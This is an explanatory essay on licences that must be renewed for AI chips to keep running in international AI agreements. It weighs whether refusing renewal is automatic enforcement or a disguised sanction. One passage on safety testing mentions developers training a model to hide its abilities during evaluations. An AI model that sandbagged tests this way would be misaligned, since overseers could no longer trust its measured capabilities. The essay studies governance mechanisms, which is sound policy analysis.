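# Refusing to renew AI chip licences: automatic enforcement or a sanction chosen by the issuer

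## How an expiring licence for an AI chip works

AI chips are the processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. An operating licence for an AI chip is a cryptographically signed message that lets one particular chip run for a fixed time or a fixed amount of work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner supplies a new licence. A chip can check the licence without a network connection, and some writers call the arrangement offline licensing.

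Several proposed international agreements on AI would use these licences between states. A state that joined would accept that its chips run only while an outside authority, the issuer, keeps signing new licences for them. The issuer could be another state, a group of states or an international body. If the issuer refuses to supply the next licence or is late in supplying it, this is a nonrenewal, and the chips stop.

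The issuer decides whether to sign each new licence for a state's AI chips. If it refuses, the state loses that computing power when the current licences lapse, and nobody has to switch anything off. Supporters therefore describe this as automatic enforcement against a state that breaks the agreement. A refusal may follow from a finding of noncompliance, which is a recorded decision that the state broke its obligations. It may also be a sanction that nobody has announced or justified. A sanction is a burden the issuer imposes on a state because of its conduct, or to change that conduct.

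### Why chips are a point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that hardware is physical and that a supplier can keep it from a given buyer. Developers also need a great deal of it. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the decade before that report. Yet high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule that targets them leaves almost all other electronics unaffected.

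Few companies can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) Partly because the supply chain is so narrow, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have a treaty track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on detecting secret data centres.

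Export controls already use the same bottleneck, but they act mainly at the time of sale. A licence requirement extends control beyond the sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide system of limits on AI computing, recommends such a requirement as a way to halt large-scale AI development "even after the hardware has already been deployed".

The concentration of supply also affects who could hold the power to renew. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), observes that a small number of allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would have to coordinate to build a licence check into every such chip. The states best placed to install the check are therefore the United States and partners such as Taiwan, the Netherlands,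 South Korea and Japan. An international agreement would also have to bind other countries, above all China.

### Petrie's design, step by step

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) aimed to describe the simplest expiring licence that could work. His design needs no new hardware. It is installed as an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, and relies on security features that Nvidia's public documentation suggests the H100 already has.

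The licence is a small file with three main entries: the identity number of the chip it is meant for, the licence's own serial number, and the allowance, which Petrie counts in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace everything a processor does. The issuer signs the file digitally with a private key, a long secret number, and the chip holds the matching public key. The chip uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since the issuer signed it. The public key cannot produce a signature, so if an owner changed the allowance, the licence would fail the check.

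When the chip starts up, it first confirms that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then searches its memory for a licence and runs four checks:

- The chip number in the licence must match the chip's own number.
- The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, so that each licence counts only once.
- The allowance must be a reasonable figure, for instance not a negative one.
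- The signature must fit the contents and must match the issuer's public key.

If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting more licences and completes no computations. If one passes, the chip records the licence's serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can then use the chip normally while the meter counts down. At zero, the chip halts and searches for another licence. Petrie would ideally let a chip hold several licences at once, so that it can move from one to the next without interrupting the owner's work. The owner loses any remaining allowance when they switch the chip off.

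His example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. He gives no clock speed, but at an assumed 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, the conversion is simple:

10¹⁵ cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹ cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A chip that ran continuously would need about 54 such licences a year. Because the meter counts cycles and not days, the same licence would last 11.6 days at 1 gigahertz. Petrie chose cycles because they closely track time in use, which makes regulation simple, and because every AI chip can count them. The issuer can write a larger or smaller number of cycles into the file.

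To obtain licences, the owner sends its chips' identity numbers to the regulator, in the simplest case by email, perhaps with details of who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. The regulator checks that the owner has permission to use them, signs the licences and passes them to the manufacturer, whose servers deliver them. Petrie would exclude the manufacturer from the decision, because a company that wants to avoid bad publicity has a conflict of interest when it comes to denying licences. But the manufacturer still controls whose licences a chip will accept, because it signs the firmware that contains the issuer's public key.

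Other designs vary the parts. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work at the research organisation RAND, describe any licensing scheme as a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. The throttle could stop the chip or only slow it down. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a chip in RAND's version falls to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) place the controls in a separate processor, sealed with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. They also consider a baseline ruleset, a limited set of computations that the chip still permits after its licence expires. These settings matter to the state whose licences are not renewed, because they determine whether a data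 centre closes or can still do work that everyone regards as safe.

### Why expiry and not a stop command

A more obvious design would let the chip run until somebody orders it to stop. Many current American proposals for "AI kill switches" are closer to this model. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes them as ways to quickly interrupt an AI system during a harmful incident. Some of the proposals would authorise government officials to order their use. Someone gives an order, and whoever has technical control over the system, the network or the power supply carries it out.

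A stop command can work when the people who control the equipment are willing to obey it, or when a court can make them. Neither is certain between states. The owner holds the chips, the building and the cables, so it controls what information reaches the chips and can block a stop command it expects. This is why Petrie and colleagues call an expiring licence the only reliable way to build any kind of remote off-switch.

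When a licence expires, the chip stops running unless it receives a renewal message, which only the holder of the private key can produce. The owner cannot forge this message, and blocking incoming messages would only keep the renewal out. A train's dead man's handle works on the same logic, applying the brakes when the driver lets go, but with a chip licence the issuer decides whether to keep someone else's machine running.

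Under a licence system, the chip stops if the issuer sends nothing, whereas under a stop-command system it keeps running. The argument for changing this default is sound, but it concerns the owner's ability to resist a decision the issuer has already made. It does not show that the issuer decided correctly or for reasons the treaty allows.

### The halt and the decision

The word "automatic" tends to obscure the difference between two events, the chip's halt and the issuer's decision. The chip stops when its meter reaches zero and its memory holds no valid licence. No official takes part in this, and the same thing happens to every owner whose licences have run out. At some point before the halt, however, an official, or a computer following an official's instructions, either signed the next licence or did not.

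Suppose state A issues licences for state B's data centres, and B's current licences expire on a Monday. A might not have renewed them because inspectors reported the week before that 2,000 of B's chips were missing, because A wants a concession in a dispute over fishing rights, or because a flood closed A's signing office. In each case, B's chips stop automatically on Monday, and the electronics go through the same steps. Whether the halt is enforcement, pressure or an accident depends on why A did not renew the licences, which the chips do not record.

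Petrie leaves the organisation that decides on licences "unspecified", but he explains that regulators can revoke the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses". He suggests that they could stop licensing particular chips if an inspection shows that those chips have gone missing, or delay licences more broadly if a frontier AI system turns out to have very dangerous capabilities. The broader delay would also stop chips whose owners had broken no rule, so nothing in the mechanism requires a finding of noncompliance before a licence is refused.

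The gap matters less in Petrie's setting because he was writing mainly about American export controls, where a national regulator works under national law and an aggrieved company has somewhere to complain. A treaty has no such institutions unless its drafters create them. The hardest parts of the negotiation are then who issues licences, on what grounds the issuer may refuse one, and what remedy there is for a wrongful refusal. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point, calling the issuing of licences "primarily a policy question, not a technical question".

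In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues list operating licences under discretionary enforcement, in which an authority can decide to restrict a particular user's chips. They distinguish this from a ruleset, which each chip applies by itself in the same way for every user. In their example, a regulator refuses to renew a licence because a developer has violated a regulation. They suggest that a licence could require the signatures of several governments, which would share the decision but leave renewal discretionary.

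They also note that an issued licence is generally sufficient proof that the issuer granted it, but that showing the issuer has not granted one is technically harder. Their concern is with states that want to assure one another that a given chip is out of operation. A state whose chips have stopped has a different problem, because it knows that no licence came but has no signed document showing whether the issuer refused, or why.

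### From export controls to treaty proposals

The idea entered policy debate in January 2024 through two American reports. In the CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses" that would make a chip's operation depend on a periodically renewed key from the manufacturer or a regulator, much as some commercial software needs a product key. The same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a similar mechanism called offline licensing. Petrie's April 2024 design drew on both.

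Smuggling was the main concern at this stage. CNAS wanted a way to enforce the rules when an owner had acquired a chip in violation of export controls or a user refused to take part in a legally required check. It mentioned international agreements as a later use.

Proposals in 2025 extended the licence to international agreements. In April, Petrie and colleagues discussed licences that all or a majority of a set of governments would have to sign. Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposed that a national regulator or a treaty body set computation quotas and issue licences for limited periods. It called the result a "controllable pause button". Under a treaty, refusing a licence would stop chips that a state had bought lawfully and voluntarily placed under the agreement. The issuer would therefore need to justify the refusal, which a smuggler could hardly demand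 for a chip they were never entitled to have.

Only three of the eight sets of measures for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 included offline licensing. Four included kill switches, and only Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of mechanisms included both. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, every AI chip sits in a monitored facility, and the last resort is to shut the facility down. They see offline licensing chiefly as a way to reduce inspectors' work. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility, not law or sovereignty, so it doesn't address whether states would accept an outside issuer.

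### What exists today

No international licensing regime for AI chips exists as of December 2026. The nearest working examples are commercial. Intel On Demand, for instance, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip, as O'Gara and colleagues note. Such products show that hardware can respond to a licence, but they were not designed to resist a government that has physical possession of the chips.

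Estimates of how long the remaining work would take differ widely, largely because they refer to different things. In 2024, Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in about three months and that firmware licensing could reach existing chips within a year. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for chips with properly hardened security. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He cited an estimate that such chips would take four more years to become widespread enough. He rated remote disablement as speculative for political reasons, because many states would find it unacceptable for anyone to hold that much leverage over them. The longer estimates are the relevant ones for a treaty, since the mechanism would have to withstand a state's attempts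 to defeat it.

So far, companies have deployed location reporting. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the US Commerce Department uses the records in audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It shows where a chip is, but the chip does not need a renewed licence to keep working.

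A pending American bill, the Chip Security Act, takes the same approach. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. Rehman (2026) quotes that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and expected the final wording in December, as part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia has said that it wants no kill switches in its chips. Supporters of the bill say it would not require any, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund does in *The Chip Security Act*.

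In a talk published as *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, argued for a licensing mechanism under which a smuggled chip "will cease operating". In November 2026 he said that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The stricter bill would be a domestic American law that is not based on a treaty.

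## The case that expiry makes enforcement automatic

When a state breaks a treaty, the other parties normally have to agree that it did so, choose a response and carry it out. They can fail at any of these steps. In May 2022, 13 of the 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for new sanctions on North Korea after it tested ballistic missiles, but China and Russia vetoed them. Governments may also hold back because sanctions would hurt their own exporters, or because they need the offender's help with something else.

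With expiring chip licences, the parties to a treaty could agree on the consequence of a breach when they sign it. If a state then broke the conditions, its licences would run out and its chips would stop working, with no new vote needed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar default, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Expiry could take effect faster than most sanctions, since the example licence in Petrie's design lasts about a week in continuous use.

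### Why supporters prefer a lapse to a punishment

The case for fast enforcement rests on how much harm a violation could do. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an unsigned memo from August 2024, argues that punishing a violation may be useless if it has already caused an AI catastrophe. It therefore calls for chips that give every major power high confidence that no rival has "the technical option of unilaterally violating" the rules.

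Some violators also don't respond to punishment. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorist organisations, which may be indifferent to it, and powerful states, which can resist it. Trade sanctions might cost a large country a lot of money and still leave its data centres running, whereas a lapsed licence takes away the computing power itself.

Refusing to renew licences would stop chips even if nobody could find them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider an agreement under which states only verify each other's compliance and rely on the threat of retaliation. A government could let some of its chips "go missing", move them to a secret data centre and blame thieves. If the chips needed licences, the issuer could refuse to license the missing ones, and they would stop working wherever they were. A government that really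 had lost its chips might welcome this, since it would help convince the other states that nobody was using them.

Supporters can also argue that numerical conditions would make it harder for the issuer to abuse its power. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, supports metered licences and calls for international limits that are as unambiguous as possible. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing, on the total that goes into any model's output. Even a hostile government would find it hard to claim that a model with a total of 10²⁶ had broken that cap. If the parties agree on the limit before anyone has broken it, they also do so without knowing whose chips it will stop.

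This is a strong argument for fixing the consequences of a breach in advance. How far it supports operating licences depends on who or what applies the conditions at renewal.

### Dalrymple's original plan

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple developed a plan that would eliminate this decision. He called the mechanism a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. As Petrie and colleagues describe the original plan, every AI chip would carry a ruleset that several states had agreed on, and would apply it without outside help. The chip would send no information to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

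The 2024 memo lists the parts that such a chip would need. A secure processor sits next to the AI chip, and instructions must pass through it before the AI chip can run them. This processor can examine a planned computation, for instance to find the maximum number of operations it would take, and block it if the ruleset forbids it. If sensors detect an attempt to open the case, the device permanently disables itself, and the memo suggests using nanothermite, an incendiary material, to do this. New rules arrive in periodic firmware updates that are signed by several parties and broadcast to the chips.

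A single chip can't measure the size of a training run, because the work is spread over thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues would solve this with signed receipts. Each secure processor attaches a receipt recording how many operations went into its results, and the next processor adds its own operations to the total. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and three groups of chips have contributed 4 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ to a model. The receipts add up to 9 × 10²⁵, so the chips can perform only another 10²⁵ operations on that model.

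Nobody in this system decides whether a particular state deserves its computing power. A state that stays within the limit keeps its chips running, however unpopular it is. If a state tries to exceed the limit, its chips block the forbidden computation and keep running everything else. This is much narrower than letting a general operating licence lapse, which can shut down a whole data centre.

Dalrymple also wanted the ruleset to restrict later rulesets, so that governments could not add, say, a requirement for chips to report back to them. But in 2025 Petrie, Dalrymple and two co-authors concluded that key parts of the plan were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody would have good reason to trust the tamper protection completely until the chips had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit them from time to time. The inspectors would need a list of owners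 and addresses, which would end the anonymity. Restricting future rules would require defining something like a "kill switch" precisely, in a language that the chip can process. The governments with the power to write the rules might also decline to restrict themselves.

### One rule for all users, or a decision about one of them

The idea of a ruleset is the part of the original plan that remains useful. A ruleset binds all users "equally and predictably", as Aarne and Petrie put it. They class operating licences as discretionary enforcement instead, because an issuer can use them to stop one user's chips.

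Rulesets and operating licences can both expire, but licences let the issuer choose whose chips stop working. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, each version of the ruleset lasts for perhaps three months, and a chip locks if its owner has not installed a newer version by then, which is meant to keep everyone on the current rules. The same update keeps every chip running, so if the governments responsible fail to produce one, their own chips lock along with everyone else's. An operating licence covers one device, so an issuer can let state B's licences lapse and renew its own on the same day.

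A ruleset can still be unfair. Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority of states could adopt a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country, and they expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules for this reason. The targeted country could at least read the rule and see that it applied to anyone else with the same chips, whereas it may have no rule to read if an issuer fails to sign a licence.

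Discretionary enforcement exists because it can do things that a ruleset can't. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, an authority grants a licence for very large training runs only to developers that have passed an audit. If a developer later fails one, nothing changes on its chips, so an issuer could respond but a ruleset couldn't. Some proposals openly include this kind of power. Under Plan A, a set of regulations described in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chips would eventually run software that lets either China or the United States halt the chips' work at any time.

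### Renewal that depends on what the chip reports

In an intermediate design, the issuer still signs each licence, but its decision depends on facts that the chip attests by signing a statement about itself with a private key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart, in their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest that renewal could depend on chips reporting their activity, location or compliance with built-in limits. They do not set out a procedure, but a simple one could work as follows. Before a licence expires, the chip produces a signed report. The issuer's computer checks the signature, compares the report with the treaty's conditions and signs the next licence if they are met.

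Location is the clearest case. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. For a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A treaty could require a chip to reply to a named server within 10 milliseconds, and the issuer's opinion of the owner would not affect the result. The measurement can still be wrong, because internet traffic often takes indirect or congested routes that may make a chip in a permitted place look too far away. O'Gara and colleagues note that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever it can't rule that out, and they list reducing false alarms as an open research question. The parties could decide in advance how many late replies count as a failure. No one would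 then have to judge each case, but the rule would sometimes stop a chip that had never moved.

Whoever runs the servers can also influence the result. Petrie and colleagues explain that an operator that can recognise a particular chip could ignore its messages, leaving the chip unable to prove where it is. They suggest hiding the chip's identity from the server and letting chips rely on servers in several states. Without such protection, an issuer that also controls the servers could make a chip fail the location check and then refuse to renew its licence because it failed.

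Reports of activity are harder to use because it's easy to check that a report has arrived but much harder to check that it is complete and honest. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could split one large training run into pieces that look like separate small jobs. Honest reports can also look suspicious. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations could be ordinary repetition or hidden work, and somebody has to decide which.

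Software can help classify the work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, which would mean mislabelling about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. The 95% figure comes from settings where the operator was cooperating. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work, which a treaty has to plan for.

All of these reports depend on the chip's security. If a state extracted a chip's private key, it could sign false reports and answer location checks from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart consider licences on current chips very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, and suggest adding safeguards such as security cameras. The cameras might well work, but a person would have to decide whether the footage shows tampering or a routine repair.

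### What a chip cannot observe

Even a perfectly secure chip would have no access to some of the most important facts. Aarne and Petrie concede that no ruleset is likely to detect malicious use, because malice usually depends on what somebody does with the result of a computation. A company and a criminal searching the company's software for weaknesses may run identical computations. An outside body could supply the missing context, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this would in effect give that body a discretionary enforcement power.

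Safety raises a similar problem. States disagree about whether some kinds of harm, such as biased answers, count as safety problems. Aarne and Petrie therefore concentrate on the danger that people lose control of a powerful AI system, which more governments recognise. A chip could enforce a rule against this only if a fully automatic test existed that developers couldn't cheat. Developers might train a model to hide its abilities during a test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

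The usual way around this is to regulate something a machine can count, such as the number of operations used in training. But *Keep the Future Human* accepts that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. With better algorithms, developers can build a more capable model under the same limit. They can also combine several smaller networks, each under the limit, into one larger system. A chip training one of these networks can't easily detect the others. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check developers' reports for warning signs, such as many similar training runs at the same time. That might catch the evasion, but it would again depend on the regulator's judgment.

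Treaty drafters may want room for judgment in any case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, requires the owner to power off AI hardware if the treaty's technical body "assesses" that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance about how the hardware is used. The owner may have done nothing wrong. Two competent inspectors could disagree about how much assurance is sufficient, and expiring licences would not settle that disagreement.

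### When renewal would be automatic

Renewal is automatic only if every ground for refusing a licence is a fact that a person or a machine can check without judgment, and the issuer has to sign when the conditions are met and refuse when they aren't. Otherwise the issuer could still punish a rival that had complied, or excuse an ally that hadn't.

Some grounds for refusal could pass this test. Suppose inspectors count the chips in a data centre against a register and find that 2,000 of 50,000 are missing. If the treaty denies licences to missing chips whatever the reason, the inspectors only have to read serial numbers, and the other 48,000 chips would keep their licences. But if the treaty instead denies licences to any state that has "diverted" chips, somebody must decide whether thieves or the government took the 2,000, and the state could lose its licences for all 50,000 based on that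 judgement.

The issuer's choice is hard to remove. A computer could sign every licence that meets the conditions, but whoever controls the computer and its private key could switch it off or change its instructions. If the chip can check a condition by itself, such as a cap on operations, the parties could put the rule on the chip and do without individual licences. If the chip needs outside information to check a condition, somebody must still send the renewal, and the treaty would need to oblige them to do so.

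## The case that refusing renewal is a sanction in disguise

An issuer that has to send each renewal can also withhold one for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Even if the issuer did this to punish the state expecting the renewal, it could truthfully tell everyone else that the licences had run out.

Critics have made parts of this objection since expiring licences entered the policy debate. Two months after the CNAS and RAND reports, Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, predicted that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government could "unilaterally shut down" their computing clusters. He noted that American officials had recently voiced a similar fear that China could remotely disable cars on US roads and cranes in US ports. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, argues that tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely would transfer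 enormous power to the United States. He connects this to "weaponized interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's term for using control of a hub in an economic network to coerce other states.

Both writers object to remote control of chips in general. Aarne and Petrie come closer to the problem with renewal, warning that an authority could use licences to restrict particular users' chips arbitrarily, and that states could demand concessions in return for the signatures that keep chips running. None of these authors argues that refusing to renew could be a sanction that passes for automatic enforcement. The argument below combines their points.

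### The argument in six steps

1. A chip stops when its allowance runs out and it has no valid licence to replace it.
2. Only the issuer can sign a valid licence, so whether the chip stops depends on what the issuer does.
3. If the treaty's rules and undisputed facts settle whether a state should get a licence, the issuer only has to apply them.
4. If they don't settle it, the issuer has to judge whether to sign.
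5. An issuer that decides not to sign because of the state's conduct, or in order to change it, has imposed a sanction.
6. Expiry therefore leaves the political judgment in place and moves it to the renewal.

The case depends on how often a real treaty would leave the issuer with a judgment to make, not on the engineering, which is undisputed. The technical literature mostly leaves that question to others. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security circuits, each of which blocks an essential function unless it has recently received a licence, and explains in a footnote that how anyone decides on those licences is outside the paper's scope. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assess only technical feasibility, write that some hardware mechanisms "automate enforcement at the chip level". That is accurate, but with an operating licence,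 the decision about the state is made by the institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, which they do not assess.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists possible grounds for refusal, but they leave the issuer a lot of discretion. The proposal would let authorities approve or deny renewals based on "current risk levels, legal status, or compliance with AI safety protocols". Approvals could be automatic in normal conditions, but the issuer could refuse if a chip moved to a prohibited country, had links to a "disallowed actor" or came under new export controls.

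A machine could check the chip's location, within limits, but somebody would have to decide who is disallowed and what counts as a link to them. The export controls are more troubling, because an issuer that is also a national government can write them itself. It could adopt a new control and refuse the next licence a day later, and the other state would lose the use of its chips without having broken any rule.

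Even a much stricter treaty than this proposal could leave the problem in place. If nine grounds for refusal were exact and the tenth was "current risk levels", an issuer looking for an excuse could always cite the tenth.

### Why the sanction is hard to see

To stop a shipment of chips, a government normally has to issue an order with a date, a legal basis and an official's name on it, but it can let a licence lapse by doing nothing. Lawyers disagree about when an omission breaks an obligation, but outsiders have the practical problem of working out what happened when there may be no order to read and no official who remembers giving one.

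The issuer may not need a finding of noncompliance to refuse renewal. In Castro's reading of the CNAS proposal, operators could lose their renewals for using chips for unauthorised purposes or for refusing to report how they used them. A state might refuse to report because it was hiding something, or because the issuer had asked for details of its military research. The issuer could deny renewal in either case without establishing which reason applied.

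An issuer can stop the chips on the same day without refusing renewal, simply by delaying its answer until the licence expires. The other state can challenge a refusal, but while the issuer says it is still deciding, there is no decision to challenge. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, for instance several days, for the owner to restore a broken connection, and suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. These are sensible precautions against a cut cable, but they don't help if the licensing office has received the application and doesn't reply. Ansari discusses systems in which several parties must approve a training run, and lists what to do about an unresponsive signatory among the major open questions.

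An expiring licence also shifts the burden of persuasion to the state that owns the chips, which has to make its case before its allowance runs out. With a trade sanction, the governments that want to impose it have to make the case, and they usually have to win over other governments for it to work. The state that owns the chips can't easily protect itself by stockpiling licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* lists stockpiling among the possible attacks on the system, and suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. In Petrie's later design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip is switched on, so even a short power cut would leave the owner needing a new licence from the issuer.

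All of this makes a renewal worth bargaining over. Aarne and Petrie warn that, under shared rulesets, the need for regular new signatures could let governments "extract excessive concessions from others". They think the danger is greatest if one government has secretly found a way to free its own chips from the signature requirement, because it could then refuse to sign and disable only its rivals' chips.

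The issuer of operating licences can keep signing them for its own chips while it waits for the other side to give in, so it wouldn't need a technical trick to apply pressure. It may ask for something related to AI, such as another inspection, but the same refusal would work just as well for demanding a fishing quota or a vote at the United Nations.

### A renewal during a trade dispute

Suppose state B has 100,000 AI chips covered by a treaty, and state A signs their licences, which last a week. The current licences all run out at noon on Friday. On Monday, B sends A the chips' identity numbers, as it does every week. On Wednesday, talks between A and B about car tariffs break down. On Thursday, B's officials ask where the new licences are, and A's licensing office replies that the application is under review.

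The chips stop at noon on Friday. If B's data centres rent out each chip for an assumed $2 an hour, they lose:

100,000 chips × $2 per hour × 24 hours = $4.8 million a day

The review lasts ten days, which brings the lost rent to $48 million, not counting the losses of the hospitals, banks and laboratories that were using the chips. During the review, B lowers its tariff on A's cars, and the licences then arrive without explanation.

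Several things could have happened at A's licensing office:

- Inspectors had proved that B moved 3,000 chips to a secret site, and A withheld the licences until B brought them back.
- A's trade minister had asked the office to wait.
- B's application included 400 chips that it had already scrapped, and a clerk put the whole file aside until somebody corrected the list.
- The computer that held A's private key had failed, and it took engineers ten days to restore the key from a backup.

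In all four cases, every chip sends the same no-licence error and does not compute. With Petrie's later design, each security circuit would produce a random number for the issuer to sign and would receive no signed reply. Anyone who examined B's chips afterwards would find the same error 100,000 times and would not learn the reason for it.

B can rule out some explanations on its own. It knows whether it moved any chips, and it can check its application for mistakes. If A also issues licences for states C and D, and their chips kept running, a general failure of A's signing computer is unlikely. B may be fairly sure by the end of the first weekend that the tariff talks were the cause.

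C and D have much less evidence. They can see that B's chips have stopped, that A says it is reviewing an application and that B blames the tariff talks. But a government that had hidden 3,000 chips would probably blame the tariff talks too. Secrecy can therefore also hurt an honest issuer. If A had acted on an inspection but published nothing, it would struggle to convince C and D that it wasn't just putting pressure on B over cars.

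### How a declared sanction differs

Suppose A had instead announced a ban on selling computer equipment to B because of the tariff dispute. This might have been just as unfair, but C and D would have known what A was doing. The table compares this kind of open sanction with a licence that the issuer leaves under review, assuming a treaty that doesn't require the issuer to give reasons.

| | Openly declared sanction | Licence left under review |
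|---|---|---|
| Who must act | A government or international body adopts the measure, and officials and companies carry it out | Nobody, once the current licences are running down |
| What the side imposing it must prove | Whatever the relevant law requires; the UN Security Council, for example, must first determine that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression | Nothing; the state that owns the chips must show that it qualifies |
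| What the public learns | Usually the measure, its target and the official reason | Perhaps only that the chips have stopped |

Declared sanctions are not always well founded. A national government can often impose them under its own law without anyone else's agreement, and the official reason may not be the real one. But once a government has given a reason, others can test it. Journalists can ask for the evidence, a court may be able to review the order, and the target knows what it supposedly has to do to get the sanction lifted. If A says only that a review is under way, it has not given a reason that anyone can test.

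Nuclear inspections are a useful comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned. As Ansari points out, it cannot shut down their facilities remotely. If its inspectors find that a state has cheated, other governments have to decide how to respond and take a visible step to do so. An issuer of chip licences could both judge compliance and impose the consequence itself.

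### Where the argument weakens

Not every nonrenewal is a sanction. If a signing computer fails or a clerk makes an honest mistake, B suffers the same losses as it would from a deliberate refusal, but nobody has imposed them because of its conduct. An issuer could still punish a state under cover of a lapse, and outsiders might be unable to tell. There is no direct evidence of how often issuers would do so, because no state has yet run its AI chips on another state's licences.

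A government also cannot fully hide a sanction of this kind. If it wants a concession, it has to let the target know. A's ambassador might mention over dinner that reviews tend to go faster when the tariff talks are going well. B would understand, and could repeat the remark to the press. The stoppage would be obvious to thousands of B's customers within minutes. A can hide only its reason, and it can hide that better from other governments and the public than from B.

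A sanction would be much harder to disguise as non-renewal if the treaty left the issuer no choice. Suppose A had to sign renewals by Thursday for every chip inspectors had counted that month. B could then show the inspectors' list to the other parties, and "under review" would no longer be an acceptable answer. A could still withhold its signature, but everyone would see that it had broken the treaty. This protection depends on both sides accepting the count. If A disputed it, somebody would again have to judge who was right.

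Another safeguard is to let more than one issuer renew the same licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a state's chips would effectively stop only if all of them refused. Suppose A, C and D could each sign for B. If A refused because of the car tariffs, B could ask C or D, and all three would be unlikely to refuse over a quarrel that concerned only A.

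Letting any issuer renew protects B only if the issuers are independent of one another. Three close allies that always make the same decision would give B little more protection than one. The arrangement also weakens enforcement, since a state that really had cheated could keep its chips running if one issuer was willing to overlook the violation. Supporters of expiring licences want a consequence that a violator's friends can't block, but a friend that issues licences could block it by renewing.

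Aarne and Petrie also think region locking is less open to abuse than individual licences. Under region locking, a chip shuts down if it can't confirm that it is near an approved server. The server's owner can choose where chips may run but can't single out particular devices, so it would be hard to cut off one company without also cutting off a favoured competitor next door. Region locking would give much less protection to a state that keeps nearly all of its chips on its own territory, because the server's owner could exclude the whole country.

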